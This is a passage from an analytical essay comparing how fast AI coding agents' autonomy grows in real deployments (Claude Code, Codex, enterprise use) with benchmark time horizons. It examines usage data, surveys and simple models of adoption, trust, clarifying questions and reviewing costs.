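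Anthropic uses Claude for similar estimates in its Economic Index. According to the January 2026 report, these estimates correlated with the time people actually spent on software engineering tasks in earlier tests. Anthropic improved the estimates substantially by having Claude reason step by step before giving a time, but like Claude's autonomy ratings, they are only directionally accurate.

### The average job

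Averages depend less than the Codex shares on how many requests each person sends, and they have grown far more slowly. In its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace, using a public dataset of job postings to calibrate the prices. The average value rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 17 months. At the rate for models since 2023, time horizons would grow 2.6-fold in six months.

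The price of a job is only a rough measure of its length, because price is the number of hours multiplied by an hourly rate. If people move from two-hour jobs at $50 an hour to four-hour jobs at $35 an hour, the length doubles but the price rises by only 40%. If they move to specialist work of the same length at a higher rate, only the price rises. Anthropic calls the price estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks with one another over time.

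The mix of work also changed, with less debugging and more writing and data analysis. The estimated value rose by 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. The overall average rose less than any of these, either because other kinds of work gained less or because lower-value kinds became more common. Even at the 43% rate, the estimated value would take about a year to double.

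The average Claude Code session could have grown in length as fast as time horizons only if the hourly price of the work fell by about half in six months. The price plausibly fell somewhat as people brought simpler kinds of work to the tool, but a fall by half is hard to believe. The average session therefore probably grew more slowly than the time horizon, although the most ambitious sessions may have grown at least as fast.

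The Economic Index measures this more directly for chat. Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai conversation in November 2025 covered work that would take a person 3.1 hours. Anthropic reported in March that the average had fallen by about two minutes by February 2026. If the average had grown as fast as time horizons, it would have reached about five hours.

Part of the reason is that personal use of Claude rose from 35% of conversations to 42%. Requests for help with personal life management averaged 1.8 hours of work in November. If all personal conversations had that average, the others averaged about 3.8 hours, and the extra personal use would have lowered the overall average by about eight minutes. Without it, the average would have risen by about six minutes, or 3%, which is still close to no growth. The movement of coding work from chat to Claude Code may have hidden some more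 growth, since people probably moved their longest coding jobs first.

### Success rates by task length

The January report also plotted how often Claude succeeded against how long a person would need. Anthropic grouped the November conversations by task, using O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and fitted a straight line to the groups' average success rates. In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. The line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success fell so slowly that the line reached 50% only when extended beyond most of the data, to about 19 hours. On METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading Anthropic model at the time, was about two hours.

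Chat users can correct Claude and break a large job into steps, which probably explains much of the difference between the 19 hours for chat and the 3.5 hours for the API. The API figure is closer to unaided work, but each API record contains only one prompt and one reply, so it does not show whether an agent finished a long job. The Index also covers all kinds of work and relies on Claude to judge success, whereas METR mostly uses software to score results. For these reasons, neither figure shows that Claude was more capable in use than in tests.

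Because the lines are shallow, small errors in judging success move the crossing point a long way. In the API data, success falls by roughly three percentage points for each extra hour of human work. If Claude rated its success five points too high, the crossing point would be about two hours instead of 3.5. In chat, success falls by only about one point per hour, so the same error would move the crossing point from 19 hours to about 14.

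The definition of success matters even more. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic counted a session as a verified success only if it had hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. Among sessions with users of at least intermediate expertise, 28% to 33% met this standard, while 91% to 92% achieved at least a partial success. The success rate for the average session is already below 50% under the strict definition, but counting partial successes would make the 50% horizon very long.

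METR gives every model the same tasks, but people choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate will be higher than on a random selection of work of the same length. API customers probably pick tasks that suit automation, and chat users pick tasks that benefit from back-and-forth, so the selection differs between the two lines.

Selection also makes the success curve a poor measure of growth. Suppose people hand over a task only if they expect at least a 60% chance of success. A better model raises that chance on their existing tasks, so they bring harder ones until the success rate is back near 60%. Both the model's ability and the difficulty of the delegated work have grown, but the curve may not have moved. Anthropic gives the same warning, noting that users may bring harder versions of what O*NET counts as a single task.

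A single measurement can't give a growth rate. Anthropic's March report measured human-only time again but did not publish a new 50% point, and the June report (Anthropic, 2026) used new sampling, which would make a later 50% point hard to compare with the first. A useful repeat would need the same classifier and sampling method, since a five-point error in the API success rate could look like more than three months of growth at the benchmark rate.

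### Long work that agents finish without help

The hours of human work in a request do not show whether Codex finished the job or how much help it needed. Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* notes that the Codex study does not directly prove gains in productivity, quality or business results. In May 2026, the first request in a thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues infer that people ask for the largest piece first and then send narrower refinements. An eight-hour request may therefore be the start of a long exchange.

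Code that developers have accepted into a project is better evidence of finished work. The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code and used language models to estimate how long each merged pull request would take an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of estimated work. A year later, 8% did, which implies that the share doubled every six months.

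This growth is slower than that of time horizons, even though it is measured by the share of extreme cases, which tends to grow faster than the length of the work. But a day's total can rise because an engineer merges more pieces of work, not only larger ones, and the engineer may have guided the agent throughout. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

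In November 2026, OpenAI published a report on its own researchers' use of coding agents, which includes the closest thing to a repeated measure of unaided work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
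| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, at least around these rates.

Fitting METR's type of curve gives a rough growth rate if each group of tasks is placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). On this estimate, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The length at a 35% success rate doubled every 3.8 months. Benchmark horizons have recently doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months, so the length of tasks that agents completed unaided inside OpenAI grew about as fast or slightly more slowly.

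The calculation uses only two months and two groups of tasks, and the March 50% point lies below the range of the data. The result also depends on both the agent's ability and how much researchers trust it. If a researcher steps in when the agent would have succeeded alone, the task no longer counts as unaided, so the unaided share can rise because researchers interrupt less. A measure of autonomy in use should partly capture this effect, though it would be a flaw in a benchmark.

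A change in the mix of tasks could also raise the average success rate. EconoTimes reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If 10% of all tasks switched from the second kind to the first, the average would rise by more than five percentage points. This would explain only part of the increase from 23% to 46%, but it could make growth slightly slower than the benchmark's appear to match it.

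Agents can also do much longer tasks under human direction. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents completed only about a third of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. Measuring the longest jobs that researchers give to agents would therefore give a figure of days, even though the task length at which agents succeeded half the time without help was still only a few hours.

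## Why the rates differ

Measures of agent autonomy have grown at very different rates. The median Claude Code turn did not get longer in late 2025, while the median Codex user's longest request grew about fourfold between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of the usual explanations account for the length of the tasks people give agents but not for how fast that length grows. For example, suppose people always give agents tasks as long as the best agents could do a year earlier. If time horizons double every four months, those tasks are always an eighth as long as the best agents can handle, but their length also doubles every four months. It grows more slowly than time horizons only if the delay gets longer. If the delay lengthens by half a month every month, task length doubles every eight months, and if it shrinks by half a month every month, task length doubles every 2.7 months.

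### New users

Anthropic attributes the flat median to Claude Code's many new users, who give the agent less freedom than experienced users do. A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the number of users grows at a constant rate g. Each user starts at autonomy level a₀ and raises it at rate h with experience, so someone who joined s months ago has reached a₀e^(hs). After a long period of such growth, the share of users who joined about s months ago is proportional to e^(−gs). The average over all users is then

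A = ∫₀^∞ a₀e^(hs) · ge^(−gs) ds = a₀ · g/(g − h)

for any h below g. The result does not depend on the date. Every user grants more autonomy each month, but enough newcomers arrive to keep the average constant.

Suppose the number of users doubles every two months, about as fast as Codex's did in the first half of 2026, and each user's autonomy doubles every six months. The growth rates are proportional to 1/2 and 1/6, so average autonomy stays at (1/2)/(1/2 − 1/6), or 1.5, times a new user's level. Users who joined at least a year ago have at least quadrupled their autonomy, but they make up only one user in 64.

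The median is flat for the same reason. Half of all users joined in the last two months, so the median user always has two months' experience. The extreme percentiles take much longer to level off. If a product starts with a group of founding users, they make up more than one in a thousand users for almost 20 months. During that time, the 99.9th percentile belongs to a founding user and doubles every six months, while the median stops growing after two months. Claude Code was less than a year old in January 2026, so the model fits its pattern of longer extreme turns and an unchanged median. The fit is only qualitative, because Anthropic counted turns instead of users, and heavy users contribute more turns.

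Dilution by new users does not stop the average from rising when the newcomers' own starting level rises. If better models or new defaults raise everyone's level at rate k, including newcomers', the average becomes a₀e^(kt) · g/(g − h), which grows at rate k no matter how many people join. The flat median turn length in Claude Code therefore suggests that better models did not lengthen a newcomer's typical turn, unless faster output cancelled the effect.

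The model does not fit the Codex data. The median user's longest request doubled about every two and a half months. With the number of users growing at the pace in the example, that median would have stayed flat if experience had been the only source of growth. Newcomers in May must have asked for longer jobs than newcomers in December, or sent many more requests.

The model also predicts what happens when adoption slows. In the table, each user's autonomy starts at 1 and doubles every six months.

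| Number of users doubles every | Average autonomy in the long run |
|---|---|
| 2 months | Constant at 1.5 |
| 4 months | Constant at 3 |
| 12 months | Doubles every 12 months |
| Never (no new users) | Doubles every 6 months |

A slowdown in adoption should therefore raise average autonomy, even if the models and people's rate of learning stay the same. But this depends on newcomers eventually behaving like earlier users. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, early users of Claude were highly technical, while the most recent ones bring tasks that pay lower wages. If later users remain more cautious however long they stay, the average will rise less than the table suggests. Companies could check whether this happens by tracking people who joined in the same month.

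### Trust and experience

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so converting them into a trend over calendar time requires an assumption about how often people use the tool.

The odds of full auto-approval rise from 0.25 to 0.67, about 1.4 doublings, over 700 sessions. Someone who runs five sessions a day reaches 700 in under five months, so their odds would double in a little over three months, slightly faster than time horizons do. Someone who runs one session a day takes 23 months, so their odds would double every 16 months.

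Even this conversion assumes that experience caused the difference. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to turn on auto-approve from the start. Some of the rise may also come from people discovering a setting they would have preferred on their first day.

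Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to step in halfway because they approve each action, whereas experienced users let the agent run and watch for trouble. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks. A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people trust agents less. The extra interruptions probably do little to shorten turns, since about 91% of experienced users' turns still end for another reason.

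People also supervise individual steps less closely when the task is complex. Anthropic had Claude judge whether a human was involved in each of nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built on its API. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. If so, longer jobs reduce supervision, and autonomy can grow without any increase in trust.

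In interviews at Anthropic in 2025, many engineers described starting with simple requests and gradually delegating harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. This learning creates a delay between when a model can do a task and when people ask it to. A constant delay does not lower the growth rate of autonomy. The time needed to build trust slows growth only if models improve faster than people can find out what the new ones are good for.

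### Model releases and product design

Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Anthropic infers from this that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". But improvements in capability could still explain the smooth rise, since people may take months to adjust to each new model.

Suppose that a new model doubles the time horizon every four months, and that each month people close a quarter of the remaining gap between their use and the latest model's ability, measured in doublings. After a few releases, use settles into a four-month cycle, with growth slowing from about 29% in the month after a release to 11% in the month before the next one. Use doubles over each cycle, as capability does. A chart of use would rise in gentle waves with no jumps, even though better models would cause all of the long-run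 growth.

If releases stopped, use in this example would keep growing for a few months and then level off. A long gap between models would therefore be a better test than smoothness, because growth that comes from trust or better products should continue through the gap, while growth that depends on capability should fade. The intervals between releases have been too short for this test. Adjustment is also not always gradual, since Jellyfish Research recorded a spike in turn length after the release of Opus 4.7.

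Product changes usually have a one-time effect. A new default can, in a week, double the share of sessions that run without approval, but it cannot keep doubling it every four months. Moving people to a different product takes longer and can look like exponential growth while it lasts. Anthropic found that Claude Code gets more autonomy than chat, even with the same class of model, which suggests that such moves matter.

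Suppose an agent takes ten times as many actions per request as a chatbot does. If the agent's share of requests rises from 10% to 90% in six months, the average number of actions rises from 1.9 to 9.1 times the chatbot's level, doubling every 2.7 months. That is much faster than time horizons grow, but the growth stops once everyone has switched. Some of the fastest growth in deployment data comes from periods like this. Among OpenAI's staff, daily Codex running time at the 99th percentile doubled every 2.3 months in the spring of 2026, while departments such as legal and recruiting were replacing ChatGPT with Codex. Running time grew proportionally more at lower percentiles. Growth that fast should not last after the switch unless the jobs themselves keep getting longer.

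### Questions that only the user can answer

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and the difference grows as tasks become more complex. Anthropic used Claude to categorize the reasons Claude Code stopped.

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
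| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In 71% of cases, Claude needed a preference, a clearer request, access or permission. A more capable model may be better at guessing what its user prefers, but it cannot supply a password or approve its own actions. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

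Questions can hold down the length of turns even when jobs get longer. Suppose they arise at random, at a rate of q per hour of human-only work. For a job of L hours, the average amount of work before the first question or the end of the job is

(1 − e^(−qL)) / q

If an agent asks an average of one question for every two hours of work, it does an average of 0.8 hours' worth of work on a one-hour job before it finishes or stops to ask. The average is just under two hours' worth for an eight-hour job, and no more than two even for a month-long job. If job length grows from one hour to eight in a year, it doubles every four months, but the average uninterrupted stretch grows only 2.5-fold, doubling about every nine months. Further increases in job length barely lengthen that stretch.

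This mechanism predicts that turns will level off while requests keep getting longer. Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, when the longest Claude Code turns among Jellyfish Research's customers showed little sustained growth while people's requests to Codex became much longer. But the two products have different users, and longer requests may also have run faster.

Agents can avoid the limit if users answer more of the questions in advance. Codex users can save instructions for a recurring job as a "skill", so they don't have to explain it each time. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June, doubling about every month and a half. Some of these skills came with the product and did simple things such as generating images. Others described a team's own procedures, which an agent would otherwise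 have to ask about.

### Checking the results

People may hold back from delegating because benchmark success overstates how much of an agent's work they can use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tests this for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark counts a problem as solved if the agent's code passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but did not meet the project's standards.

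Reviewers also disagree with one another, so METR had the maintainers review human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests.

A gap of this kind makes use grow more slowly than test results only if the gap widens. If people could always use half of the work that passes the tests, usable work would grow as fast as test results. A constant demand for higher reliability doesn't slow growth either, since METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate have doubled about as fast as those at 50%.

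METR found what it calls weak evidence that scores from maintainers improve more slowly than scores from automated tests. Across five models released from mid-2024 to September 2025, the maintainers' score improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 20. When METR kept only models that had set records, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' score improved faster. The models are now more than a year old.

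The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. Many of the rejected solutions might have become acceptable after a round of comments. If so, people could still delegate the work, but they would have to step in more often. Usage records would then show agents completing larger jobs without working correspondingly longer between messages.

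The effort of checking work also affects what people delegate. An engineer at Anthropic said Claude was excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Software often meets this condition because people can run the code and its tests. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. Delegation could therefore grow quickly until people have handed over most of the easily checked work, then slow down even as time horizons keep doubling.

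Reviewing can also limit how much work people delegate in total. Suppose reviewing a job takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it. Someone with four hours a day for reviews can then accept at most 40 hours' worth of agent work a day, however capable the agents are. Beyond that point, the total can grow only as fast as reviewing gets faster. People could still replace many short jobs with a few long ones, because the limit applies to the total and not to the length of each job.

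### What people say they can delegate

Surveys show that much of this caution is deliberate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey, conducted between July and October 2025, of people who build agents for banks, technology companies and other organisations. Of the agents in use or in trials, 68% took at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Human review was the most common way to evaluate an agent's work, reported for 74% of systems. In 16 of 20 detailed case studies, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, mainly for reliability, which was also their biggest challenge.

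A better model does not make an agent with a fixed limit of ten steps more autonomous until someone changes the design. Pan and colleagues also found that some teams ran older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break a workflow tuned to the old model. This could make autonomy in companies grow in occasional jumps, well after the models have improved. But the survey covers one period in 2025, so it cannot show whether companies have since raised their limits, and most of its respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events.

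In Anthropic's survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average. Anthropic notes that they interpreted "fully delegate" differently, some as work that needs no checking and others as work that needs only light oversight. The answer options are also too broad to measure growth. The lowest of the five bands in the study's questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, is 0 to 20%, so an engineer who went from delegating 2% of their work to 18% would have doubled that share more than three times without changing their answer.

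The staff recalled using Claude in 28% of their daily work a year earlier. If their memories were accurate, the odds that a piece of work involved Claude doubled about every six and a half months, more slowly than time horizons did over most of that year. This measure includes work where Claude did only part of the job, so the share of fully delegated work may have grown at a different rate.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude users in a survey what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, 33% of about 9,700 respondents chose 30 to 60%, 14% chose 60 to 90%, and about 4% said AI could do their whole job. The headline overstates this result, since about half of respondents put the share at 30% or more. These answers look much more optimistic than those Anthropic's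 staff gave eight months earlier, but people may believe AI could do a task alone and still not want to hand it over.

Responsibility is one reason the rates differ. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less AI autonomy when they were answerable for the outcome and more when the work was demanding. Better models make demanding work easier to delegate, but they do not change who is responsible for the outcome. If responsibility keeps people from delegating some tasks, delegation should hardly grow for those tasks but grow normally for the rest.

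*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) asks which kinds of work developers are comfortable delegating fully, from mechanical edits through substantial coding to decisions such as whether to accept a pull request. The answers don't give a doubling time, but repeating the question could show whether such limits move, with people handing over new kinds of work rather than only more of the same kind.

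### Organisations

People with access to the same models use them very differently. Johnston and colleagues compared how much of these people's AI use had moved from ChatGPT to Codex by 11 June 2026. They measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and generates.

| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |
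| Outside organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |

Agents generate far more text per request than chatbots do, so the last column exaggerates how many people delegate work. Among engineers at outside organisations, Codex produced 88% of output tokens in total, but on average only 27% of each engineer's tokens. Most of the difference from OpenAI therefore comes from how many people use an agent at all. Capability can't explain that difference, although OpenAI's staff are unusual in their skills, their interest in the product and their unlimited use of it.

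These figures support the view that institutions set the pace. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. On this view, benchmark time horizons grow quickly partly because they measure the kind of work where AI improves fastest, and organisations take time to adapt even to those improvements.

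Johnston and colleagues draw on the history of electric power to explain why adaptation can be slow. Many factories first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else as it was. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own smaller motors and rearranged the floor, which took decades, partly because it was expensive. Reorganising work around software agents requires much less physical investment, so Johnston and colleagues think it could happen faster.

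OpenAI's own experience suggests that organisations can adopt agents quickly. Outside organisations used Codex in mid-2026 about as much as OpenAI's staff had in the second half of 2025, so they were roughly six months to a year behind. By March 2026, Codex produced more than 90% of the average OpenAI engineer's output. Legal and recruiting staff barely used it in January but had mostly switched to it by early May. The company ran training sessions and collected regular feedback during this period. The speed of the switch is evidence against the assumption that organisational change always takes years, but it doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, because the training and feedback were organisational changes too.

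Outside OpenAI, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of business customers that generate the most output tokens per active user with typical firms, those in the middle of the ranking. The top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many in June, so the ratio doubled about every three months. Use at typical firms grew only 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold over the past year, depending on the industry, so it doubled every 8 to 13 months, much more slowly than time horizons.

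If use at typical firms grew steadily through the year, use in the top group must have doubled every two and a quarter to two and a half months. That is faster than time horizons doubled, although both groups had the same models. OpenAI re-ranks the firms each month, so the top group is always the current heaviest users, and its growth looks faster than that of any fixed set of firms. More tokens can also mean more requests instead of more independent work. Still, the difference between the groups is large enough to suggest that a firm's own choices affect the growth of use at least as much as the models do.

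Agents are also reaching new professions quickly. OpenAI reports that the number of weekly Codex users at business customers has grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering since February. If these increases took four months, the number of legal users doubled about every 18 days. Under the dilution model, if the autonomy each user gives agents doubles every six months, the average legal user would give them only 11% more autonomy than a complete beginner, and the average engineer 40% more. Rapid adoption within an organisation may therefore do little to raise average autonomy at first.

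At OpenAI, Codex's share of the average engineer's output rose from roughly the current level elsewhere, about 27%, to more than 90% in three to nine months. If engineers elsewhere follow the same path from June 2026, their share will pass 90% by about March 2027. If it is still near 27% then, the delay in adoption is getting longer, as one would expect if institutions rather than models set the growth rate.
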